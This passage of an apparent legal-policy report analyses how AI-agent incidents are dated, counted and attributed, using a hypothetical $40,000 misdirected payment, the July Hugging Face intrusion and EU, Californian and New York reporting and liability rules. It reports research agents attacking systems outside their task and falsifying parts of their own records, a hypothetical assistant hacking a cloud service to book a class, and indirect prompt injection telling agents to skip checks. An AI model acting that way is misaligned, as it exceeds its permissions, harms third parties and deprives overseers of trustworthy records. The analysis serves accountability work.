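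The owner neither made the request nor carried out the reset. The request did no damage, and a more capable agent could have granted it harmlessly, so the reset is the obvious date for the act. The loss could also date from the reset, or from when the owner next needed the email account, much as a supplier may lose nothing until its invoice falls due.

### How incident databases date and count these events

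The AI Incident Database (2026) gives 30 July, the day of Anthropic's announcement, as the incident date in its entry on the Anthropic package. The entry, which the editor created on 8 August, describes this date as a fallback to the first public disclosure. This is a reasonable convention when the date of an event is uncertain. But a researcher who used the entry to measure the delay between harm and disclosure would get zero, because the database uses the same day for both.

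The database also divides Anthropic's announcement into more than one incident. Incident 1628 covers the package. Incident 1629 covers another Anthropic model, which reportedly scanned 9,000 targets and compromised a real company's application. Some of the evidence overlaps, since a news article filed under 1629 begins with the package. The split fits Atherton and McGregor's preference for separate records in such cases. It also means that the number of incidents in the database does not depend on whether a company announces several events together.

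Under the same rule, the July attack could be recorded as at least two incidents, one for the Modal customer from 9 July and one for Hugging Face from 11 July. A broader record could also cover both. Hugging Face treated the 17,600 actions it recovered as a single campaign with two stages. About 700 agents took part, but hardly anyone would count 700 incidents, because the agents shared credentials and methods and had the same victim.

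The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, also includes a date of occurrence among a report's basic facts. The OECD's broad definition of an incident would allow one report on the whole of July or several on parts of it. For Hugging Face, the date of occurrence could reasonably be 8, 9 or 11 July. The OECD's automated monitor groups news articles into events, but publication dates do not show whether articles about May's warning signs and articles about July's break-in describe one event or two.

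### How disclosure limits what case reports can show

Unlike experiments on failed tasks, case reports can document real victims, real delays and the confusion of staff who did not yet understand what was happening. But they cover only incidents that somebody found and chose to publish. Chan reports that Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. These figures don't give a rate of harm for commercial agents, because the runs were security tests without the usual safeguards.

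The company under investigation may also decide what investigators see. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts did come from those days. The period OpenAI set excluded the messages of May, the access to the Medicare portal on 18 June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

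The investigation shows how much the selection of records can matter. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, and later about 285 chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues asked for more because they could not trace most of a sample of attack messages to an author. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. Wijk and colleagues learned only with this larger set that agents had falsified parts of their records. A report based on the second set would have described many events accurately but wrongly treated the transcripts as reliable.

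OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements during drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. Without OpenAI's cooperation there would have been no transcripts to study, but a company that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over the result.

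The investigators could not test their account by rerunning the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI did run related experiments on how often a model would attack systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the decision to test without those protections mattered a great deal. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and they measured a general tendency, not what would have happened at Hugging Face on 11 July.

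## Legal rules that fix the date of an incident

Wijk and colleagues could describe the Hugging Face attack without giving it a single date. Courts and regulators often have to choose one, because the date can determine which law applies, whether a claim is too late, which insurance policy pays and when a report is due. They use different dates for these purposes, so one loss can have several legal dates.

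Most of the rules come from cases about trains, lung disease and chemical waste. No published judgment seems to apply them to a chain of AI agents, so applying them to the $40,000 payment is an argument by analogy. Legislators did write the reporting laws for AI. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software, but they don't apply until December 2026. Nearly all the rules in this section concern harm, since a failed task that harms nobody rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

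### Which law governs

When a wrong crosses a border, a court must first decide whose law to use. The classic American case is *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892). Railway workers in Alabama failed to spot a defective link between two freight cars. The link broke in Mississippi and injured a brakeman. He and the railway were both from Alabama, and Alabama law would have allowed his claim. But the court applied Mississippi law, under which he lost. It reasoned that the carelessness in Alabama gave nobody a claim until it injured someone.

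The first Restatement of Conflict of Laws, a summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1934, turned this into a general rule. The place of a wrong is the state where the last event necessary to make someone liable occurs. In one example, A posts poisoned sweets from state X to B in state Y. B eats them in Y, falls ill on a train in state Z and dies in state W. The place of the wrong is Z, where the poison took effect. The last event necessary for liability may therefore come before the worst of the harm.

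Suppose the record service is in California, while the company and its bank are in Virginia, one of around ten states that still use this rule. The company had no negligence claim until it lost its money, so the last event is the settlement at 17:00. A Virginia court would probably apply Virginia law, even if the record service made all its mistakes in California. If the company had kept the account in Texas, the court could apply Texas law for the same reason, although nothing else happened there.

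Results like that helped to turn most states against the rule. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), New York's highest court applied New York law to a car accident in Ontario because the driver, the passenger and the trip all came from New York. The second Restatement (1971), which about half the states follow in injury cases, directs courts to the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute and the parties. Judges consider where the injury occurred, where the conduct occurred, where the parties are based and where their relationship is centred. In the payment case, a judge could give weight to both the wrong answer at 09:02 and the loss at 17:00 without deciding which was "the" moment of harm. (A contract between the company and the record service might also specify the governing law, which would usually settle the matter.)

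The EU's Rome II regulation is closer to the older American rule. A court generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it took place or where its indirect consequences are felt. There are exceptions, such as when both parties live in the same country. In *Lazar* (2015), a woman died in a road accident in Italy, and relatives living in Romania claimed for their own losses. The EU's Court of Justice treated those losses as indirect consequences of the accident, so Italian law applied. If the supplier in the payment case went bankrupt in Poland because the payment never arrived, a court might similarly treat the bankruptcy as an indirect consequence of a loss that occurred elsewhere.

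Financial loss is hard to locate, however. In *Universal Music* (2016), a mistake in a contract drafted by a Czech law firm committed a Dutch company to pay about five times the intended price for some shares. The Court of Justice held that payment from a Dutch bank account was not enough on its own to place the damage in the Netherlands. The case was about which country's courts could hear the claim, but judges try to read those rules consistently with the rules on which country's law applies. The location of the company's account at 17:00 might therefore not be decisive in Europe.

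Rome II uses the loss to determine the relevant place, but whether the regulation applies at all depends on the date of the act that caused the loss. The Court of Justice held in *Homawoo* (2011) that the regulation covers events giving rise to damage only if those events occurred on or after 11 January 2009.

### When the time limit for a claim begins

Legal claims expire after a fixed period, often between two and six years. Lawyers say a claim "accrues" when the period starts.

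Under the older rule, the time limit for suing starts when the injury occurs. In *Cartledge v. Jopling* (1963), English steelworkers had breathed in dust that damaged their lungs years before any doctor could have detected the damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the six-year limit had started with the damage and that the men had sued too late. The judges disliked the result, and Parliament changed the law for personal injuries within months.

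The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Urie had worked on steam locomotives for about 30 years, inhaling silica dust, and became too ill to work in 1940. He sued in 1941 under a law with a three-year limit. The Court held that his claim was in time, because he couldn't have known about the injury until symptoms appeared. This is the discovery rule, which many states now apply to at least some kinds of claim.

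The discovery rule leaves open what the injured person has to discover. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a patient learned in January 1969 that an antibiotic had probably damaged his hearing, but only in 1971 that his doctors should not have used it. The Supreme Court counted the two-year limit for filing a claim from 1969, because by then he knew of the injury and its cause and could have asked other doctors whether the treatment was careless.

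In the payment case, the claim accrues on Monday at 17:00 if the rule is accrual at injury. Under the discovery rule, the date could be Thursday, when the supplier complains and the company learns of its loss. But the company may not know that the record service was the source until someone reads the specialist's trace, and under the reasoning in *Kubrick* the limitation period would start then. That could be a day or many months later, depending on whether the specialist's supplier kept a trace and agreed to share it. Most discovery rules also count what a reasonably careful claimant would have found out, so a company couldn't postpone the deadline indefinitely by never asking for the trace.

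*Law Society v. Sephton* (2006) gives some support for preferring 17:00 to 09:05. Accountants had negligently approved the books of a solicitor who was stealing from his clients. The Law Society, which ran the fund that compensated such clients, sued the accountants. The House of Lords held that the limitation period did not begin until a client claimed on the fund, because before then the Law Society faced only a possible loss. The company was arguably in the same position at 14:00, when the bank could still have stopped the transfer.

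A contract claim may have an earlier date than any of these. In England and in many American states, it accrues when a party breaks the contract, even if no one has lost anything yet. The record service broke its contract on Friday if it had promised to verify changes of account, or at 09:02 on Monday if it had promised accurate answers. The company could therefore be too late to sue for breach of contract but still in time to sue for negligence over the same $40,000.

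### Which year's insurance pays

An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that occurs while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes decades later. This rule works well for a fire but was very hard to apply to asbestos. A worker might inhale fibres in 1950, develop scarring over the following years and be diagnosed in 1975, by which time the manufacturer had bought policies from several insurers.

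American courts developed four rules for dating an incident, known as triggers. The table applies them to the payment, assuming that the relevant policy expired at midnight on Tuesday and a new one began.

| Trigger | What must fall within the policy period | Date in the payment case | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contact with the harmful condition | Monday 09:02, when the chain receives the wrong number | Old |
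| Injury | The actual damage | Monday 17:00 | Old |
| Manifestation | The damage becoming apparent | Thursday | New |
| Continuous | Any part of the process from exposure to manifestation | Monday to Thursday | Both |

*Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981) is the best-known case for the continuous trigger. Keene had made insulation products containing asbestos and faced thousands of lawsuits. Each insurer favoured a theory that dated the injuries outside its own policy period. The federal appeals court in Washington held that every policy in force at any time from the first exposure to the diagnosis was triggered, and that Keene could choose which policy would pay for a given claim. It reasoned that a company buys liability insurance to get rid of the risk of future claims, and that the insurers' theories would have left Keene with part of that risk.

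In *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral Insurance* (1995), the California Supreme Court applied the continuous trigger to pollution by Montrose, which made the pesticide DDT. Admiral pointed out that some of the contamination was known before its first policy began, and that a federal agency had already named Montrose as potentially responsible. The court held that this did not rule out coverage, because Montrose's legal liability was still uncertain.

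The analogy with the payment is weak for two reasons. Standard liability policies of this kind cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and a misdirected payment is neither. The continuous trigger was also meant for injuries that develop gradually, and the company's loss did not develop between Monday evening and Thursday. The trigger might fit better if a chain of agents leaked customers' records a few at a time from November to February and the policy covered such leaks.

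Insurance against professional errors and cyberattacks is more often written on a claims-made basis, which means that the policy in force when somebody makes a claim against the insured is the one that pays. If the company demanded its money from the record service the following February, the policy in force that February would pay. Many such policies also exclude mistakes made before a "retroactive date", so the insurer has to date both the mistake (Friday) and the demand (February), while the time of the loss may not matter. The company's own crime insurance may instead cover losses discovered during the policy period, as some such policies do.

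An occurrence policy gives the parties a reason to argue about when the damage happened. A claims-made policy largely avoids that argument, but a firm that stops renewing it can be left uninsured for mistakes it has already made.

### Dates in the EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It would not help the company in the payment case, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Money sent to the wrong account is not covered. The directive's introductory text also excludes information as such from what counts as a product, which would make it harder to treat a wrong account number as a defect.

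In another hypothetical case, a woman buys a personal assistant agent that comes on the market in January 2027. The assistant delegates tidying her files to a specialist agent. In March 2029 the manufacturer releases an update. In June the specialist misreads a storage service's reply and reports that her family photographs are duplicates, so the assistant deletes them. She notices in August. In February 2030 she learns that the update was defective and who made it.

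When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider, among other circumstances, when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when it left that control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer that can still update the agent in June 2029 therefore can't insist on being judged by the standards of January 2027. But the court may not find the agent defective solely because a better version exists or comes out later.

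A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within its control. If a safety update is missing, nobody has to establish on which day between 2027 and 2029 the manufacturer should have sent it, because the defence fails whichever day it was.

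The woman has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that could be liable. In her case, all three conditions are first met in February 2030. This discovery rule is more generous than the one in *Kubrick*, and it suits chains of agents because a victim may learn last which company is responsible.

Regardless of what she knows, her right to compensation also ends ten years after the product went on the market, in January 2037, unless she has started proceedings by then. For personal injuries that were slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. If the update of March 2029 was a "substantial modification", the ten years run from that modification instead. According to the introductory text, an update or an AI system's own continuous learning could be one.

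The new rules cover products that come on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. In the original text, one article applied the new rules to products marketed "after 9 December" and another left products marketed "before that date" to the old directive, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. For the assistant agent, a lawyer would therefore first check the release date, which was more than two years before anyone delegated anything.

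### The EU's deadline for reporting serious incidents

The European AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

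The reporting period can also start, "where applicable", when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital tells its provider about an injury a week after learning of it, the provider could have only about eight days left to report it. A provider that doesn't yet understand the incident can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must also not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This restriction would help preserve the agents that an investigator needs for a replay.

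A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a Polish newspaper article, explains that the harm may come through a chain of later decisions, for example when a person acts on the system's wrong output. The phrase doesn't limit the number of links in that chain. If a specialist agent reports a wrong drug dose, an orchestrator puts it in a treatment plan and a doctor follows the plan, the specialist agent's error has indirectly led to the patient's injury.

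The provider still has to find a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which gets harder with each company between its system and the harm. The word "indirectly" also leaves open whose system led to the harm. The orchestrator's provider might blame the specialist, and the specialist's provider might answer that its system accurately repeated what a database had returned. On the wording alone, both providers could have to report if both systems were high-risk, while the operator of an ordinary database would have no duty under this article.

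Guidance from the European Commission, which the Act required by 2 August 2025, should help here. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early October. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a one-to-one relation between cause and incident. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from the interaction of several AI systems. They seem right about cases like the pricing programs they describe, which pushed up German fuel prices by reacting to each other. Their objection is weaker for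 the drug dose, where "indirectly" already covers the route from the specialist to the patient.

It is also not fully clear whether Article 73 currently binds anyone. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus, that delays the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law does not delay Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore lists incident reporting as in force for providers of AI in some of these regulated products.

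The delayed provisions include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that until those rules apply it has no high-risk system and nothing to report. The Omnibus strengthens this argument for existing products, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the delayed date unless their design later changes significantly. Against this, one could argue that the legislators moved the dates of some provisions and deliberately left the date of the reporting duty unchanged. The provider's argument looks stronger based on the text, but no court has ruled on it.

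Article 73 does not cover the payment case on either view, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The company became aware of the incident on Thursday, so if paying suppliers were listed and $40,000 counted as serious harm to property, the report would be due by the Friday two weeks later.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years to penalise an infringement, counted from the day it occurs or, if it continues, the day it stops. The Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it receives the incident reports for those that are high-risk. A failure to report would presumably begin when the reporting deadline passes. Whether it then continues until the provider reports is open to argument. If it does, the Office could have years longer to impose a penalty.

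### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the reporting rules

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match the code: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

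Under the code, the five-day reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July 2026, at least three days after it knew of the harm, so its report was due by 25 July. If the period had started when OpenAI learned of the harm, the report would have been due by 22 July, only two days after OpenAI learned that its model was involved.

This is also the closest case to a regulator applying a dating rule to AI agents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says that OpenAI filed a report but doubts that the Act required it. His account comes from a training company's blog and lacks independent confirmation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One likely reason for doubt is that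 the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Even if OpenAI filed a report, that would not show that a regulator had accepted its choice of 20 July.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, meaning the most powerful general-purpose ones.

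| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers bodily injury or death from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a "single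 incident". How investigators count incidents could therefore affect whether a developer has to report. For example, $1.2 billion of damage spread evenly over four companies would meet the threshold if it counted as one incident, but not if it counted as four.

"Discovers" and "determines" could also give different dates. A developer might discover disturbing messages on Monday and determine only three weeks later, after an internal review, that they were part of a critical safety incident. If New York's 72 hours ran only from a formal conclusion, a slow review would postpone the deadline. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 also started the clock when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, the 72 hours would have started on Monday if the messages were enough to support that belief.

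Neither law applies, because the payment is far too small and the company is not a frontier developer. If their deadlines did apply, discovery on Thursday would make a report due by Sunday in New York and by the Friday 15 days after discovery in California.

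## Who answers for the harm along the chain

A court that has fixed the date of the $40,000 loss still has to decide who pays for it. The orchestrator can't, because an AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts the case of a passenger who relied on wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot about a bereavement discount. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own advice. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, because the chatbot was simply part of its website. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, the standard summary of US agency law likewise treats a computer program as an instrument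 of the person using it.

Courts therefore look for a person or company behind the agent to hold responsible. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records the discussions of a working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, convened by Singapore's media authority. The group found it fairly easy to identify who is responsible when an agent follows its instructions, but hard when it departs from them. The payment is an easy case in this respect because the orchestrator paid a supplier's bill, as the company wanted, although it relied on a wrong fact.

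### The parties behind each link

The group's working list has nine kinds of actor. Six matter most for the payment:

| Party | In the payment case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee who gave the bill to the orchestrator | The instruction |
| Deployer | The company | The permission to pay without a check |
| Orchestrator's developer | The firm that sells the payment agent | How the agent delegates, and when it asks for approval |
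| Specialist's developer | The firm that supplies the lookup agent | Whether the agent checks what it finds and reports doubts |
| Model provider | The firm whose language model runs the agents | The model's general reliability |
| Tool operator | The record service | The accuracy of the record |

The company is both the deployer and the victim. It still owes the supplier $40,000, even if the orchestrator was at fault. The stranger who received the money normally has to return it. If he has vanished, the company bears the loss unless it can pass it to someone else in the table. It is unlikely to recover the money from the bank, because American payment law generally lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone, as long as it doesn't know that the name doesn't match.

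### Negligence and proximate cause

A negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Proximate cause, an American term, limits liability to the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Publishing a changed account number without verifying it is careless because somebody may pay the wrong person, which is what happened. If the company had then missed a loan repayment and lost its offices, the record service could have argued that this loss was too remote.

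Each party's negligence occurred at a different time. The record service was negligent on Friday, when nobody verified the entry, and the tool call on Monday only passed the error on. The specialist's developer was negligent at the 09:03 handover, or earlier, when it designed an agent that doesn't check. The company's negligence dates from the payment order at 09:05 or from the permission behind it, and would reduce what the company recovers.

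Courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is money, but an exception fits the record service well. Under the second Restatement of Torts, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions can be liable for what they lose by justifiably relying on it. The service would therefore dispute whether the reliance was justified, which depends on what the chain did between 09:02 and 09:05. The exception matters most if the specialist's developer, rather than the company, holds the subscription, because the company then has no contract with the service to sue on.

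Foreseeability poses little difficulty here, but it did in the IMDA group's own example. Alice tells her assistant agent to book a class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her personal details is down, so the agent hacks into it, which disrupts the service and exposes other customers' documents. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up. Legally, a defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not the way it came about. Even so, the group thought it arguable that a break-in was too far removed from the ordinary use of a personal assistant to be foreseeable. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one has foreseen trouble. Unless the kind of trouble is also specified, that argument would make any harm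 an agent causes foreseeable.

### Later acts, honest mistakes and planted records

A court may decide that the real cause of a loss was something another party did after the defendant's carelessness. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and if it is significant enough, the defendant escapes liability. Under this doctrine, the focus is on the action at 09:05. The record service would point out that two agents had the number before any money moved and neither checked it.

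This defence would probably fail if the later party simply made a mistake. A later party's ordinary carelessness rarely excuses an earlier party who should have expected it, and a firm that sells bank details should expect its customers to use them. An agent's output also probably does not count as an independent act, and if the orchestrator is only an instrument, the intervening act was the company's.

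Suppose instead that an attacker broke into the record service on Friday and planted the number. A deliberate crime is more likely than a mistake to break the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Payment fraud is the obvious risk of storing bank details, so the service would be liable for the theft if its security was weak. If its security was reasonable, the service wasn't negligent, and the company may have a claim only against the thief, who has probably emptied the account by Thursday. After a typing mistake, the money may still be in an honest stranger's account. The company might therefore recover everything after a mistake and nothing after an attack, even though Monday's trace would look the same.

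The attacker might also have added hidden text telling agents to skip their usual checks. That would be an indirect prompt injection, which, unlike a false number alone, contains an instruction the model should resist. Responsibility would then extend to the specialist's developer and the model provider. Some of the IMDA group counted vulnerability to hostile prompts among the general risks that model developers should test for.

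### Answering for somebody else's agent

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a clerk at the record service mistyped the number in Friday's entry, the service is liable for the clerk's mistake. The doctrine fits the orchestrator poorly because the orchestrator is neither an employee nor capable of committing a legal wrong.

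The delegation is central to the doctrine, because liability depends on who was working for whom. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine needs a principal who authorised the act, and that no human authorises the particular chain when agents choose one another across companies. This objection is weaker for the orchestrator, because the company authorised it to pay suppliers, but it does apply to the specialist. An outside firm that supplies an agent resembles an independent contractor, and a business generally isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness, except for some duties it cannot delegate. However, a firm can be an agent in the legal sense even though its software can't. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed on the theory that a vendor of hiring software was the employer's agent.

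Product law has a separate rule for component parts. In the United States, the maker of a part is liable if the part was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in fitting it into a product and the fitting made the product defective. The assembler is responsible for the finished product. Srinivasan argues that the rule presupposes that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator picks its specialists while it runs, so its developer might count as the assembler of a product whose parts it never saw. That result would make some sense, because the developer chose to sell a product that assembles itself. If the company had connected the specialist itself, the company would look more like the assembler.

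Under the component rule, the key moment is therefore 09:00, when the orchestrator chose the specialist, and liability extends to the orchestrator's developer. It extends to the specialist's developer only if the specialist was itself faulty. The rule would be of little help to the company, because American product liability law rarely covers purely financial loss. It would matter if the chain had passed on a wrong drug dose and injured a patient.

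### Joint and several liability

When several wrongdoers cause one indivisible loss, joint and several liability lets the victim collect all of it from any of them, so the victim can pursue whichever liable party has money. The doctrine focuses on the harm at 17:00, the loss to which everyone contributed.

Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on the record service, 20% on the specialist's developer and 30% on the company. These shares of fault add up to 100%, which the degrees of responsibility in causal models need not do. The company can recover $28,000. Under joint and several liability it can collect all of this from the service, which must then seek $8,000 from the specialist's developer. Many American states have limited this rule. If each defendant owes only its own share and the specialist's developer is bankrupt, the company gets only the service's $20,000.

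Under full joint and several liability, a victim must show that each defendant was at fault and helped cause the loss, but working out their exact shares is mainly the defendants' problem. Srinivasan therefore overstates the burden of proof in saying that the victim would have to identify each developer's causal contribution, which requires records of what passed between the agents. A court would still need those records to decide whether the specialist's developer belongs in the case.

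### Delegators, acceptors and preventers

These doctrines can be combined in many ways, and several writers have looked for a simpler principle. One candidate is that whoever delegates a task stays responsible for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns of long chains in which each agent acts as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". It calls for stricter "liability firebreaks" around irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database. A firebreak is most naturally read as a point where a delegator must either take responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human.

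In the payment case, the lookup was harmless but the payment was not, so the firebreak would belong just before 09:05, and the company would answer for everything its chain did below that point. This could seem unfair, because the company would be insuring other people's work even though the request was sound and it couldn't see inside the specialist or the record service. A defender of the principle could reply that the company chose to let a chain of strangers spend its money and could have demanded that each supplier promise compensation. An injured outsider would also have one known defendant. The reply holds for a large company that negotiates its contracts, but a small one usually has to accept the suppliers' terms.

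Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds the receiver of a result responsible for accepting and using it. He works from promise theory, an account of cooperation in which no agent can make promises on behalf of another. A provider can only offer a result, which the receiver is free to refuse. Burgess applies this to an agent's working loop. The language model is responsible for responding to the prompt, and the agent for acting on the model's reply. When a tool returns a result, the agent must accept or reject it, and is still responsible for rejecting it if the result is false. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

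Under this principle, the specialist's side is responsible for accepting the number at 09:02, and the company is responsible for acting on the report at 09:05. The bank would arguably be responsible for accepting the order, and a patient for swallowing the dose. The main problem is that the person farthest downstream is often the least able to check, while a liar upstream largely escapes blame. Burgess replies that a receiver can protect itself by getting the same service from several providers. He also concedes that providers remain responsible for serious bugs and for keeping the promises they advertise, and that negligent policies on either side can shift the blame. These concessions bring the principle much closer to ordinary negligence. It works best where a second source is easy to consult, as an old invoice was here.

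A third principle places the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, made this idea famous around 1970, and courts have applied a version of it to misdirected payments. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), a fraudster emailed false bank details to a company buying trucks, which wired about $570,000 to the wrong account. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer because it had received conflicting instructions and could have telephoned to check. This closely resembles the payment case. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a federal appeals court sent a similar dispute back for trial on whether either side had failed to take ordinary care.

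*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives the principle some support with an economic model of agents that operate their customers' accounts. In the model, an agent's provider invests too little in safety when platforms or other people bear part of the harm. The numerical simulations are only illustrative, so they can't show how large the effect would be for any real provider.

After a loss, however, almost anyone can look like the cheapest preventer. If 30 customers pay the same supplier, one call by the record service when the number changes is cheaper than 30 calls by the customers. But if the thief has also corrupted the service's contact details, the company's call is the better safeguard. Judges can reduce this problem by setting rules in advance for classes of transaction, such as requiring payers to confirm every changed account by telephone. Firms would then know the rule before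 any loss, although it would give the wrong result in some cases. For payments like this one, such a rule seems the most workable of the three principles, but a rule for Alice's agent seems harder to write.

### Statutes and bills

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. Srinivasan complains that the statute doesn't specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. On the statute's wording, all of them do, but it leaves open how they share the loss. In the payment case, it would stop the company and both developers from blaming the software, but the record service could still blame the company.

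Congress is considering a narrower measure. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the federal computer-crime statute in three ways:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
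- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
- Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

The first of these leaves it unclear whose recklessness counts, which matters because software has no state of mind. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an outline in which Hawley spoke of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That wording would require a person to have been reckless when deploying the agent. The present statute generally requires intentional access, which Dickinson Wright notes is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill would not cover the payment, because none of the company's agents hacked anything.

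The bill had not become law as of the latest reports. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called it "upcoming" on the morning of 1 October. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. Dickinson Wright's 9 November article still treats it as pending.

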